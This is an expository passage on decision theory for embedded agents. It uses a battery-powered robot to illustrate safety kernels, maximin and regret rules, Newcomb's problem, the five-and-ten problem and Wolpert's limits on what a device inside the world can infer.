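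A slow blue car therefore first looks red, and the self-driving car concludes that the other car is fast. One step later, the cars are close enough for the sensor to work, and the other car looks blue. Ordinary updating would leave an empty belief set, because a fast car can't become slow. But Rakow lets the self-driving car form each belief from its whole sequence of observations, so it can conclude that the other car was slow all along and that the first reading was wrong. It can then drive straight on. It recovers in time only because it didn't have to decide about the turn right after the first reading.

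Rakow's engineers can specify statements that every belief must satisfy, such as that a car's type never changes. These statements determine what the car can reconsider. If the engineers had also required the car to believe that its sensor was always right, no belief would have fitted both readings.

An agent could also use Delgrande and Levesque's whole numbers for surprise to decide in advance what to reconsider first. A robot might treat a work step that uses 3 units as less surprising than a broken gauge, and so conclude from a reading of 1 that it is at (field, 1). Its model would then no longer be purely possibilistic, and the robot would still have to decide whether to permit such work steps in future.

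An agent can notice an error only if its belief set is small enough for an observation to contradict. Suppose the robot gets a gauge, which reads 4 just after the robot has worked. That reading contradicts the two-member belief set for "worked", but it fits the nine-member set from the larger regulating set. A robot with the larger regulating set would have no reason to suspect that its gauge was stuck.

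## Choosing without probabilities

A robot with a model of the possible states still has to choose an action. If its only goal is to keep its battery from running out, it can work out from the permitted transitions which actions are safe. If the goal is also to produce as much as it can, it has to compare actions that may turn out well or badly, and different rules for doing this without probabilities often lead to different choices.

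### Staying safe forever

Suppose that some states are acceptable and the robot wants to remain in acceptable states forever. We can find all the states from which it can guarantee this:

1. Start with the set of all acceptable states.
2. Delete every state in which each available act may lead outside the set.
3. Repeat the second step until there is nothing left to delete.

For the battery robot, the acceptable states are the ten in which it has some charge. The first round deletes (field, 1), because working and returning both leave the robot with no charge. Each of the other nine states has a safe act. For example, the robot can return from (field, 2) to (dock, 1) and recharge there. The second round deletes nothing, so the algorithm stops with nine states.

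Deleting (field, 1) makes some acts in the remaining states unsafe. If the robot works at (field, 3), it will still be running one step later, but it may have only 1 unit left, and then nothing can save it. These are the acts that remain:

| State | Safe acts |
|---|---|
| dock, charge 1 or 2 | stay |
| dock, charge 3 to 5 | stay, leave |
| field, charge 2 or 3 | return |
| field, charge 4 or 5 | work, return |

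A robot that starts in one of these states and chooses only from this table never runs out of charge, whether its work steps use 1 unit or 2. Unlike a strong cyclic plan, the table doesn't rely on a fairness assumption.

The algorithm finds the *largest* safe set. Let S be any set of acceptable states in which the robot can stay forever. Every state in S has an act that leads only into S, so no state in S can be the first of them to be deleted, and the algorithm keeps them all. *A Provably Correct MPC Approach to Safety Control of Urban Traffic Networks* (2016) makes the same point using unions. Combining two safe sets gives another safe set, so a largest one exists if there are any. The algorithm always stops if there are finitely many states, because every round but the last deletes at least one, but it may run forever if there are infinitely many.

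If we stop early, after k rounds, the remaining states are those from which the agent can stay acceptable for at least k steps, as *Scalable Computation of Controlled Invariant Sets for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2020) explains. Suppose we remove the dock, so the robot can only work, and each work step now uses 0 or 1 units. The first round deletes (field, 1), the second deletes (field, 2), and after five rounds no states are left. A robot with 3 units can therefore count on two more steps but not three.

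Ait Si, Girard and Saoud (2026), in *Specification-aware Robustness Margins for Symbolic Controllers*, write the test for a safe act as a formula. If Δ(x, u) is the set of states that can follow state x when the agent does u, then u keeps the agent inside Z when

∅ ≠ Δ(x, u) ⊆ Z.

Δ(x, u) must contain at least one outcome, because otherwise an act with no outcomes would count as safe. A planner with an empty belief set makes the same mistake. Ait Si and colleagues also calculate how much extra disturbance an act can tolerate before one of its outcomes falls outside the target set. At (field, 5), a work step could use 3 units instead of 2 and still leave the robot in a safe state. At (field, 4), using 3 units would leave the robot with only 1, which isn't safe. So if the robot's rules might be slightly wrong, it has a reason to go home from (field, 4) even though the table permits it to work.

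The algorithm assumes that the robot can tell which state it is in. If it can't, we have to run the algorithm on belief sets, because two states may each have a safe act without having one in common.

### Viability kernels

In 1985 Jean-Pierre Aubin introduced the *viability kernel* of a set of acceptable states. It contains each state from which *at least one* permitted history stays in the set forever. We calculated one earlier when we required that the robot's charge never reach 0 and deleted the states this left without a successor.

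The viability kernel can include unsafe states when an agent controls only part of what happens. In the world without a dock, it contains all five field states in which the robot has charge, because the model permits work to use 0 units every time. But the robot can't make that happen, and the algorithm finds no safe states in that world. The set that the algorithm finds is called the *discriminating kernel*. *Safety Preserving Control Synthesis for Sampled Data Systems*, by Mitchell, Kaynama and colleagues, equates it with the maximal robust controlled invariant set. A third set, the *invariance kernel*, contains the states from which *every* permitted history stays acceptable. Mitchell, Budzis and Bolyachevets (2019) construct sets of all three types by treating a system's inputs as best-case, worst-case or a mixture of the two.

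| Kernel | What has to stay acceptable | For the battery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Viability | at least one permitted history | nine states |
| Discriminating | every history that can result from some policy | nine states |
| Invariance | every permitted history | no states |

The invariance kernel is empty because the rules permit the robot to leave the dock and work until its battery is flat. The other two kernels contain the same nine states, but they don't justify the same acts. Working at (field, 3) is compatible with the viability kernel because the history can stay acceptable if the work uses 1 unit, but it isn't a safe act.

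### Three rules that disagree

A robot that never leaves the dock is safe but produces nothing. To choose among safe acts, it has to compare their outcomes. Suppose it must pick one of three fields for the day, and its output depends on whether the weather is dry or wet.

| Field | Dry | Wet | Worst | Average of best and worst | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravel | 4 | 4 | **4** | 4 | 6 |
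| Clay | 10 | 0 | 0 | **5** | 4 |
| Mixed | 7 | 2 | 2 | 4.5 | **3** |

One act *dominates* another if it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. A fourth field that yielded 3 units in dry weather and 1 in wet would be dominated by the mixed field, so the robot could rule it out. Decision theorists agree that we should reject dominated acts, according to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), and the hard part is choosing among acts that nothing dominates. None of the three fields in the table dominates another.

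*Maximin*, which Abraham Wald proposed, ranks each act by its worst outcome, so the robot goes to the gravel field.

*Hurwicz's rule* gives the worst outcome a weight α between 0 and 1 and the best outcome a weight of 1 − α. With α = 1 the rule is the same as maximin. The robot chooses the gravel field when α is above 0.6 and the clay field when α is below 0.6. At exactly 0.6, all three fields tie. A possibilistic model doesn't determine α, so it has to come from the agent's attitude to risk.

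*Minimax regret*, which goes back to Leonard Savage, compares each outcome with the best one available in the same state. The difference is the regret. In dry weather the best output is 10 units, and choosing gravel has a regret of 6. In wet weather the best is 4, and choosing clay has a regret of 4. The robot picks the act whose largest regret is smallest, which this time is going to the mixed field.

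*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* points out that people sometimes confuse maximin with minimax regret, though the two rules lead to the same choice only in special cases. One such case is when the best available outcome is the same in every state. Each regret is then a constant minus the outcome, so the act with the best worst outcome also has the smallest maximum regret.

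The rules also require different information. For maximin and Hurwicz's rule, the robot only needs the set of possible outcomes for each act, which it can get from a transition relation. For regret, it also needs to know which outcome of one act goes with which outcome of another. The relation lists what can follow from working at (field, 4) and what can follow from returning, but it doesn't pair these outcomes. We have to add something like the weather to the model before we can work out what would have happened if the robot had acted differently. Comparing acts state by state for dominance requires the same extra information.

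In *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, Denœux (2018) applies five rules to an investor's choice among stocks and gets five different rankings. He calls such disagreement disturbing and looks for general conditions that would favour one rule over the others.

### Why only the best and worst outcomes count

Leonid Hurwicz proposed his rule in a series of discussion papers in 1951. According to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), he cared less about the weighted average than about the larger class of rules that depend only on each act's best and worst outcomes. He and Kenneth Arrow later showed that anyone who accepts a few conditions must use a rule in this class.

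Their subject was complete ignorance. Arrow and Hurwicz (1977), in *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance*, take this to mean that no prior information gives any state a distinguished position, and they don't assume a fixed list of states. An agent with a possibilistic model is in much the same position with regard to the outcomes its model permits. In the version given by Maskin (1979), in *Decision-Making under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, the conditions are:

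1. The agent's choices come from a single ranking of acts, which doesn't change when it gains or loses other options.
2. Relabelling the states or the acts makes no difference.
3. If two states have the same outcome as each other for every act, merging them makes no difference.
4. If an act is good enough to choose, then so is any available act that does at least as well in every state.

The theorem is that a rule meets these conditions exactly when it ranks acts only by their best and worst outcomes, and never ranks an act lower because one of those outcomes is better.

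To see why, suppose the worst outcome is 0 and the best is 10. Let (0, 10) be an act that yields 0 in one state and 10 in another.

1. Because labels don't matter, (0, 10) and (10, 0) tie.
2. Splitting the first state into two duplicates doesn't matter either, so (0, 0, 10) and (10, 10, 0) tie.
3. By relabelling, (10, 10, 0) ties with (0, 10, 10). So (0, 0, 10) and (0, 10, 10) tie.
4. Any act (0, p, 10), with p between 0 and 10, does at least as well as (0, 0, 10) in every state and no better than (0, 10, 10) in any. It therefore ties with both.

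So an act that yields 0, 9 or 10 is no better than one that yields 0, 1 or 10. *Dynamic consistency and decision making under vacuous belief* (2012) credits Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe with a later theorem that reaches essentially the same conclusion from weaker conditions.

Maximin and Hurwicz's rule meet all four conditions, but minimax regret fails the first. If we add a rice paddy that yields 0 in dry weather and 9 in wet, the largest regrets are 6 for gravel, 9 for clay, 7 for mixed and 10 for the paddy. The robot now prefers gravel to mixed, although neither field has changed and it would not choose the paddy.

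Deriving maximin from the theorem takes one more assumption, which John Milnor introduced in 1954. If two acts tie, a compromise halfway between them is at least as good as either. For example, the acts (0, 0, 10) and (0, 10, 0) tie, and (0, 5, 5) is halfway between them. So when the worst outcome is 0, a best outcome of 5 is as good as a best outcome of 10. Repeating the argument lowers the best outcome to 2.5, 1.25 and so on. If very small changes in outcomes can't make the ranking jump, the best outcome doesn't matter, and the rule must be maximin. Hurwicz's rule with any weight on the best outcome violates Milnor's assumption because it can rank the compromise below the acts it came from.

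### Merging states and the trouble with equal weights

If we give every state the same probability and choose the act with the highest average, the choice can depend on how we divide the states. With dry and wet weather as the two states, the averages are 4 for gravel, 5 for clay and 4.5 for mixed, so the robot goes to the clay field. If we divide wet weather into light rain and heavy rain, which have the same effect on output, the averages become 4, about 3.3 and about 3.7. The robot then goes to the gravel field, even though it has no new information about the weather.

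The condition about merging states rules this out, and Maskin thinks it captures complete ignorance better than any other condition. Denœux gives an absurd example of a violation, in which he splits one economic scenario according to whether there is life on Mars, which has no effect on any stock. The investor using equal weights then switches to a different stock, and switches back on learning that Mars is lifeless.

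The problem is worse for histories. For the robot that works once per outing in fixed weather, twenty outings gave 2 sequences of charge use in the history set but 1,048,576 in the transition relation on place and charge. The probability that every work step uses 1 unit is one half if the 2 sequences get equal weights, but less than one in a million if the 1,048,576 do. The second weighting also gives a 99.7 percent probability that the robot uses 2 units on between 4 and 16 of its outings, although the actual number can only be 0 or 20 because the weather is fixed.

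However, the merging condition also has a drawback, since its proof made (0, 0, 10) tie with (0, 10, 10), even though the second act dominates the first. In *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, Gustafsson (2022) turns this into an impossibility theorem. No rule can produce transitive preferences, ignore added options, treat the states symmetrically, allow us to split states freely, and always prefer a dominating act. Gustafsson finds the other requirements compelling, so he gives up the freedom to split states. He concludes that sensitivity to how we divide states is a general problem, not one specific to equal weights.

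He therefore still needs a correct way to divide states. He suggests distinguishing two states if some *possible* option, available or not, has different outcomes in them, but admits that this would probably produce a huge number of states. Schwarz, in *Gustafsson on decision-making under ignorance*, suspects that the results would be terrible. If you had seen 1,000 ravens, all black, and could bet on the colour of the next one, equal weights on finely divided states would lead you to bet against black, because there are many more ways for a raven not to be black than to be black.

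For a possibilistic model, it seems better to keep the merging condition and give up something else. The list of states depends on how much detail the modeller includes, so a choice that depends on that list reflects the modeller's description rather than the world. An agent can also recover most of what it loses by using dominance to break ties. It would then choose (0, 10, 10) over (0, 0, 10) whenever both were available. Its preferences wouldn't be quite transitive, because each of these acts would still tie with (10, 10, 0), but it would never choose an act when a dominating one was available.

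### When a catastrophe is always possible

Under maximin, a remote possibility can determine a choice by itself. In another example, Schwarz imagines finding a plastic bag in a park. Someone offers you a million pounds unless the bag contains a red tetrahedron with certain letters on it in green ink, in which case you owe them a penny. Under maximin you refuse, because you could lose a penny by accepting. He concludes that there is no good way to decide without probabilities, and thinks this helps explain why a rational agent can always assign some.

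The example shows that we shouldn't throw away information about what is likely. We know that few bags contain such a thing, and a model that merely permits it leaves this knowledge out. An agent may not always have such knowledge, but maximin also has a problem that doesn't depend on probabilities. Suppose lightning may strike whichever field the robot chooses, and that this is as bad as losing 100 units of output. The worst outcome of every act is then −100, so all three fields tie under maximin, as would a field that yields nothing in any weather.

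Hurwicz's rule does no better. The worst outcome is equally bad for every act, so for any α below 1 the rule ranks acts by their best outcomes alone, and even a very cautious robot goes to the clay field. The safety algorithm also fails. If lightning can destroy the robot in any state, every act may lead outside the acceptable set, so the first round deletes everything.

This case is realistic for an embedded agent. A crude model is attractive because it can still be true, but it is true only if it permits everything that can happen, which for nearly any physical agent includes being destroyed. Maximin also lets a small difference between worst cases decide the choice. If the clay field has a shed that would reduce the damage from lightning from 100 to 99, a robot using maximin goes there, regardless of the output on ordinary days.

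Maskin introduced into the theory the requirement that adding a state in which all acts have the same outcome never changes the choice. This would make the lightning irrelevant, but it conflicts with the four conditions of Arrow and Hurwicz. To see why, we can add two states to any set of acts, one in which every act has the worst outcome in the table and one in which every act has the best. All the acts now have the same best and worst outcomes, so they tie under the four conditions. By Maskin's requirement, they must have tied before we added the two states. A rule that meets all five conditions therefore always treats all acts as equally good, so any rule that prefers some acts to others must violate at least one condition.

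#### Leaving the catastrophe out

The robot could delete lightning from its model and use maximin on what remains. It would then go to the gravel field, and the safety algorithm would work again. But the model would be false, and the robot's guarantees would hold only on days without lightning. Deleting lightning also requires judging that it is rare enough to ignore, which is a judgement about probability. If the robot had ignored work steps that use 2 units for the same reason, it might have emptied its battery.

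*Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* (Puppe and Schlag, 2006) gives a more principled version. Milnor's argument for maximin, it points out, assumes that any outcome can occur in any state. If all outcomes in the bad states are worse than all outcomes in the good ones, an agent can rank acts by their worst outcome in the good states alone and still satisfy all of Milnor's axioms. The symmetry condition doesn't apply between good and bad states, because no outcome can occur in both.

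So the robot may keep lightning in its model and ignore it when choosing, but the axioms don't require this, and they also allow the robot to consider only the lightning. If the ranges overlapped, because some lightning strikes did less harm than a bad day in dry weather, Puppe and Schlag's theorem would apply. Their axioms would again single out maximin, and the robot could no longer ignore the lightning. A robot that ignores the bad states also ignores the shed, even if the shed would prevent nearly all the damage.

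#### Comparing regrets

With minimax regret, the robot still chooses the mixed field. Every act has a regret of 0 when lightning strikes, so the new state doesn't change any act's maximum regret. The shed at the clay field raises the regret of the other two fields in that state to 1, which is less than the regrets they already have. Minimax regret therefore weighs a difference between acts in a catastrophe by its size, which seems right.

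The robot gives up a stable ranking of its options. Its preference between gravel and mixed depends on whether the paddy is available, so whoever writes the list of options partly controls the choice. The robot also needs a model detailed enough to match each outcome of one act with what would have happened under another. This is easy for lightning, but it may be hard to say whether a work step that used 2 units in one field would have used 2 in another.

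#### Breaking ties

A robot can use maximin and break ties between worst outcomes by comparing the second-worst, then the third-worst, and so on. This rule is called *leximin*. With lightning in the model, the outcomes from worst to best are −100, 4, 4 for gravel; −100, 0, 10 for clay; and −100, 2, 7 for mixed. The robot goes to the gravel field, as it did before, because its second-worst outcome, 4, is the highest.

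The drawback is that the choice depends on how we divide the states. Suppose one field yields 1 unit in dry weather and 2 in wet, and another yields 2 in dry and 1 in wet. The fields tie. If we divide wet weather into light and heavy rain, the first field yields 1, 2 and 2 in dry weather, light rain and heavy rain, and the second yields 2, 1 and 1, so the robot prefers the first. If we divide dry weather instead, it prefers the second.

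Maskin shows that this drawback is hard to avoid. Suppose we accept his requirement about states in which all acts are equal, and also want a single ranking that satisfies symmetry and respects dominance. If only the order of the outcomes matters and there are infinitely many levels of outcome, the rule has to be leximin or its optimistic counterpart, which starts with the best outcomes. If the sizes of the differences matter too, and the ranking is continuous and doesn't depend on the units, the rule has to be equal weights. All three rules depend on how we divide the states.

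We can break ties without this dependence by comparing the worst outcomes first and, if those tie, the best. *Analyzing Games with Ambiguous Player Types using the MINthenMAX Decision Model* (2016) studies this rule, which uses only the best and worst outcomes and so fits the Arrow and Hurwicz theorem. But once lightning is in the model, the worst outcomes always tie, so the robot chooses by the best outcome alone and goes to the clay field, even though the rule was designed for caution. The shed would also still determine the choice, as it does under leximin, because under both rules other outcomes matter only when the worst ones are exactly equal.

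#### Ignoring hypotheses on which no act matters

The robot could ignore every state in which all its options have the same outcome and then apply maximin. This excludes the lightning state only if no option changes the outcome there. If the robot can also hide in a bunker that limits the damage to 50 and produces nothing, the lightning state counts again, and the robot will go to the bunker every day.

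A gentler method puts lightning in a separate hypothesis and gives each hypothesis a probability. Let p be the probability that only dry and wet weather are possible, and 1 − p the probability that lightning may also strike. The robot takes the worst outcome under each hypothesis and averages the two, weighted by these probabilities. Gravel then scores 4p − 100(1 − p), mixed scores 2p − 100(1 − p) and clay scores −100(1 − p). The last term is the same for all three, so gravel scores highest for any p above 0, and the robot doesn't need to know its exact value.

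The robot does need to know something about p when there is a shed. Clay then scores −99(1 − p), which beats gravel if p is below 1/5. At p = 0.95, the gravel field's advantage on ordinary days is worth 3.8 and the shed only 0.05, so the robot goes to the gravel field, as most people would advise. The bunker wins only if 50(1 − p) is more than 4p, so p must be below about 0.93.

This is probably the most sensible of the replies, but it brings back probabilities, this time for hypotheses. The robot also has to decide which possibilities belong together in one hypothesis. If it counts lightning as possible on an ordinary day, the worst outcome is −100 under both hypotheses, and all three fields tie again.

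## When the world depends on the agent's own choice

When the robot chose between gravel, clay and mixed fields, the weather was the same whichever field it picked. An embedded agent's circumstances aren't always independent of its choice in this way. If the world contains copies of the agent, for instance, some facts about the rest of the world vary with what it chooses. A history set can express this, because a constraint can forbid combinations of an act and a circumstance without specifying which causes the other.

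### Newcomb's problem as a history set

The best-known case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take either a closed box alone or both that box and an open one containing $1,000. A predictor that is never wrong has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty if it expected the agent to take both.

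| | Predicted one box | Predicted both |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take both | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

If the model permits all four histories, taking both boxes dominates taking one, because it yields $1,000 more whatever the prediction was. Maximin leads to the same choice, since the worst outcome is $1,000 for taking both and nothing for taking one.

The constraint that the predictor is never wrong removes the two histories in which the prediction and the act differ. Each act then has only one possible outcome, $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both, so an agent that uses maximin, or Hurwicz's rule with any weight, takes one box. Minimax regret can't use the reduced table, because calculating regret requires comparing the two acts under the same prediction, and only one act remains under each. If we restore the removed entries to calculate the regrets,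 the agent takes both boxes.

The same two histories remain whether the predictor read the agent's program or the prediction somehow made the agent conform to it. Like Willems's description of a resistor, the constraint does not specify the direction of causation.

A causal decision theorist would object to the deletion. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes this view as judging an act by its causal consequences and treating the choice as an independent intervention on the world. The agent's choice now can't change whether the money is already in the box. The two deleted histories won't happen, but we need them to work out what the agent would get by choosing differently.

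A case without a predictor shows why the objection matters. Suppose a robot's program sends it home early exactly when its battery has a crack. The permitted histories pair going home early with a cracked battery, and staying out with a sound one. If a cracked battery is the worst outcome, a robot that applies maximin to these histories stays out. This is clearly a mistake, because staying out can't prevent the crack. But the history set has the same form as in Newcomb's problem, with two acts, two circumstances and only the matching pairs permitted.

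Someone who takes one box can reply that the constraint about cracks holds only for robots that run the old program. A robot that chooses by maximin runs a different program and can stay out with a cracked battery, so the modeller was wrong to delete that history. But Newcomb's predictor is right about any program the agent might run, including one that uses maximin. The reply works if the predictor really has this ability, but it depends on whether the constraint would still hold if the agent chose differently, and the history set doesn't contain that information.

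### Sending wrong predictions to Nirvana

Deleting histories leaves gaps in the table. This is inconvenient for methods that keep the agent and the environment separate, such as Cartesian frames, which need a world for every pair of agent and environment options. Alexander Appel and Vanessa Kosoy fill the gaps by treating each possible prediction as a separate environment in which that prediction is fixed from the start. If the agent then does something other than what was predicted, it goes to "Nirvana", an infinitely good outcome.

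| | Environment with "one box" fixed | Environment with "both" fixed | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 1,000,000 | ∞ | 1,000,000 |
| Take both | ∞ | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The worst outcomes are the same as after the deletion, because adding an infinitely good outcome to a set that already has a finite one doesn't change the minimum. The agent judges each act by the environment that is worst for that act, so it never counts on reaching Nirvana. If the agent has to choose several times, Appel and Kosoy use one environment for each policy, where a policy is a complete rule for what to do after every possible course of events. An agent with two possible acts in each of ten situations has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, policies.

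If the agent maximises its worst *expected* payoff, it can exploit Nirvana by tossing a coin. Either prediction is then wrong half the time, so the agent's expected payoff is infinite in both environments. Appel and Kosoy therefore allow only deterministic policies. A purely possibilistic model doesn't have this problem, because the coin may still land as predicted, and the worst history yields only $1,000.

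Nirvana and deletion can give different results if the agent sees the prediction before it acts. Suppose the closed box is made of glass, and the predictor fills it if and only if it expects the agent to take only that box after seeing it full. An agent that finds the box empty takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

In the environment where the prediction is fixed as "takes both boxes", the glass box is empty. An agent that would take one box if the glass box were full therefore never gets the chance to refute the prediction, and it gets $1,000 instead of Nirvana. Its worst outcome is the same as for an agent that would take both, so maximin can't separate the two policies. If we delete wrong predictions instead, the one-box policy yields $1,000,000 and the two-box policy $1,000. But to know which predictions are wrong, we have to include the agent's program in the state, because the events alone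 don't show what it would have done with a full box.

### Acts that the model rules out

Suppose the agent sees that the glass box is full. The model permits no history in which the agent sees this and takes both boxes. Maximin evaluates an act by its worst outcome, but taking both boxes has no outcomes in this case.

The same thing happens to any robot whose model includes its own program. The robot with four memory values always works when its memory is "out", so no permitted history has it returning from (field, 4) with that memory value. If the robot used this model to check whether working was the right choice, it would have no alternative to compare it with.

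Mathematicians usually define the minimum of an empty set of numbers as infinity, so an act with no outcomes counts as the best act. An agent that finds the glass box full then takes both boxes, even though it was sure it wouldn't. Nirvana has the same effect here, because after seeing the full box, the agent knows it can refute the prediction by taking both.

This convention also limits what the agent can know about itself. If its model rules out one available act and gives another a finite worst outcome, the agent will take the act that was ruled out, which makes the model false. So an agent that follows the convention can't have a true model that rules out any of its available acts before it chooses. In particular, if the agent is deterministic, it can't have a complete and true model of itself.

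We can instead count an act with no outcomes as the worst. The agent then never takes such an act, so the model's exclusion of it turns out to be correct. Suppose an agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. If its model permits only histories in which it takes the five, taking the ten has no outcomes and counts as worst, so the agent takes the five. It never observes anything that contradicts this model, because it never takes the ten. A model that permits only histories in which it takes the ten would likewise lead it to take the ten. The same happens if we leave acts with no outcomes out of the comparison.

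### The five-and-ten problem

Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that runs into this problem through valid logic. It knows its own source code and that of its universe, which pays out whatever amount the agent takes. The agent searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y", where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10. If it searches for long enough, it always finds such a proof and takes the 5, although we would expect it to find none.

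In logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false. Let P be the statement "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0". The argument goes as follows.

1. Suppose there is a proof of P. Given enough time, the agent finds it and takes the 5.
2. The agent then gets 5, so the first half of P is true. It doesn't take the 10, so the second half is true as well.
3. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent can prove this too, because it knows its own code.
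4. Löb's theorem states that if we can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", we can prove P.
5. So P is provable, and the agent takes the 5.

P includes the claim that every history in which the agent takes the 10 yields nothing. This claim is true only because there are no such histories. For the same reason, it is also true that every such history yields a million dollars. The agent's mistake is to treat one of these claims as a forecast of what it would get by taking the 10. Demski and Garrabrant note that further thought or learning doesn't correct this mistake.

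The agent's code favours the 5 because it takes the 10 only by default. Demski and Garrabrant also consider an agent without a default, which looks for any proof of what each act yields and then takes the better act. This agent's choice depends on the order in which it searches for proofs.

A robot can avoid empty cases by comparing its acts in a model that leaves out its own program, but it then has to decide what else to leave out. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that leaves out its program but keeps the constraint that the prediction is right takes one box. A causal decision theorist would also drop the constraint, since the prediction is right only because of the program, and would take both boxes. The dispute about Newcomb's problem is therefore partly about which facts an agent should hold fixed when it imagines acting differently.

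### Agents that assign probabilities to their own acts

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* develops a theory of Bayesian agents that predict their own acts as well as their observations. Each of an agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe that includes the agent, so the agent's act can be evidence about the rest of that universe. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, for example, two copies of an agent each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A Bayesian agent of this kind expects its copy to make the same choice, so it cooperates. Maximin gives the same result once we delete the histories in which the copies choose differently.

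A model with probabilities can represent how reliable an imperfect copy or predictor is. Suppose that Newcomb's predictor is right with probability p, whichever act the agent chooses. Taking one box has an expected payoff of 1,000,000p, and taking both has one of 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − p). An agent that treats its act as evidence should take one box if p is above 0.5005. A possibilistic model of a predictor that can make mistakes has to permit all four histories, even if the predictor errs only once in a million. Maximin then leads the agent to take both boxes, just as if the prediction had nothing to do with its choice.

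We can improve on this if we know a limit on the number of errors. Suppose the agent faces the problem 100 times and the predictor errs at most once. Always taking one box then yields at least $99,000,000, while always taking both yields at most $1,100,000, so the agent takes one box. But such a limit is as hard to establish for a real predictor as for a gauge.

The Bayesian agent can also find similarities between agents without being told about them. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses a prior that favours simple universes. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, so the prior gives it more weight. A possibilistic agent has no such prior, so its model needs another source for the constraint that links it to its copy.

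A Bayesian agent that gives every act some positive probability never has to divide by zero. It can be 99.9 percent sure that it will work and still calculate what would follow if it returned. But the result may be misleading. Suppose the robot believes that it would return from (field, 4) only if its motor controller were faulty. Its calculation for returning then assumes a fault, so returning looks terrible and the robot works. As a result, it never gathers evidence about how returning would go without a fault.

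The paper's convergence theorem seems to allow such cases. If an agent's prior includes the true universe, its predictions converge to the true probabilities of what happens. The theorem guarantees that the agents get close to a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs, even if those beliefs are wrong about actions it never takes.

### Programs that no system can run

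Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi use the runs-and-systems framework from computer science to study *knowledge-based programs*, whose instructions depend on what an agent knows. The agent's knowledge depends on the whole set of runs, but that set also depends on what the agent does. A system implements the program only if following the program with the knowledge the agent has in the system's runs produces exactly those runs.

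Some programs cannot be implemented by any system. Suppose an agent has a bit that starts at 0, and its only instruction is "set the bit to 1 if you know that it will never be set". If no run of the system ever has the bit set, the agent knows that the bit will never be set, so it has to set it, which is a contradiction. If the agent does set the bit in some run, then just before setting it, the agent knew that the bit would never be set. But whatever an agent knows is true, so this is also a contradiction. An agent that counts excluded acts as best has the same problem, because it does a thing exactly when it is sure that it won't.

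The instruction "set the bit to 1 if you know that it will be set" has the opposite problem. It fits a system in which the bit always stays at 0, because the agent then doesn't know that the bit will be set. It also fits a system in which the agent sets the bit on the first step, because the agent then knows this from the start. The program therefore doesn't determine what the agent will do. Similarly, the rule that counts excluded acts as worst doesn't determine which bill the agent takes.

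Both programs refer to the agent's own future. The problem does not arise if the agent has a clock and each instruction depends only on what the agent knows about the present and the past. We can then build the system one step at a time. The possible courses of events so far determine what the agent knows, which determines what it does next. Its action and the rules of the environment then determine the possible courses of events one step later. For example, exactly one system implements "Return if you know that you have at most 3 units of charge" from given initial states.

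### What a device inside the world can infer

The bit program fails because its one instruction undermines itself. A theorem by David Wolpert applies to every device that answers questions about a world it is part of. *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) starts with a set U of possible histories of the universe. A *device* is a pair of functions on U. The setup function X gives the device's setting in each history, including the question it has to answer. The conclusion function Y gives its answer, 1 for yes and −1 for no, and each answer occurs in at least one history.

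Let Γ be any function on U with at least two values, such as tomorrow's weather. The device *infers* Γ if, for every value γ, it has a setting x such that in every history u with X(u) = x,

Y(u) = 1 exactly when Γ(u) = γ.

This means for each question of the form "Is the value γ?", some setting guarantees a correct answer. The definition uses only the set of permitted histories and no probabilities.

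*Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) gives an example with three histories. The version below uses weather in place of the original numbers.

| History | Setting | Answer | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | yes | dry |
| b | 2 | no | dry |
| c | 1 | no | wet |

Setting 1 correctly answers "Is it dry?" in both histories where it occurs. Setting 2 correctly answers "Is it wet?", since it occurs only in history b, where the answer is no and the weather is dry. The device therefore infers the weather. Setting 2 is right more or less by accident, and Wolpert acknowledges that the definition still counts this as inference. The generous definition makes the impossibility results stronger, because they also hold for any stricter one.

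No device can infer everything. Let Γ be the device's own answer Y, and consider the question "Is your answer no?" To infer Y, the device would need a setting x such that, in every history with that setting, it answers yes exactly when it answers no. At least one history has the setting x, and the device's answer in that history can't be both yes and no, so the device can't infer Y.

Unlimited computing power doesn't help, and neither does answering after the event or having the correct answer written into the device's program. Wolpert therefore concludes that Pierre-Simon Laplace was wrong, in a limited sense, to think that an intellect that knew every force and position could calculate the whole future. Even in a deterministic universe, no such intellect inside it could be sure of answering every question about the future correctly.

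Wolpert shows that for any given function, we can define a device that infers it, so the limit doesn't put any single fact beyond the reach of every device. The theorem also doesn't prevent an agent from predicting its own acts. A robot can always answer "Will you answer yes?" correctly by saying yes. It fails only on "Will you answer no?", because both yes and no would be wrong.

Wolpert requires correct answers because he thinks the usual definition of knowledge is too easy to satisfy. Under that definition, an agent knows whatever is true in every history it considers possible, so it knows every logical consequence of what it knows. Someone who learns the product of two huge primes would then know the primes. We could even say that a rock on the moon knows whether it is in sunlight, because its temperature depends on this. A rock can't answer questions, so it isn't a device in Wolpert's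 sense.

Two devices are *distinguishable* if every setting of one can occur together with every setting of the other. His other main theorem is that two distinguishable devices can't infer each other. Suppose two such devices, (X₁, Y₁) and (X₂, Y₂), could infer each other's answers.

1. Device 1 has a setting x₁ that correctly answers "Does device 2 answer yes?" With this setting, Y₁ = Y₂.
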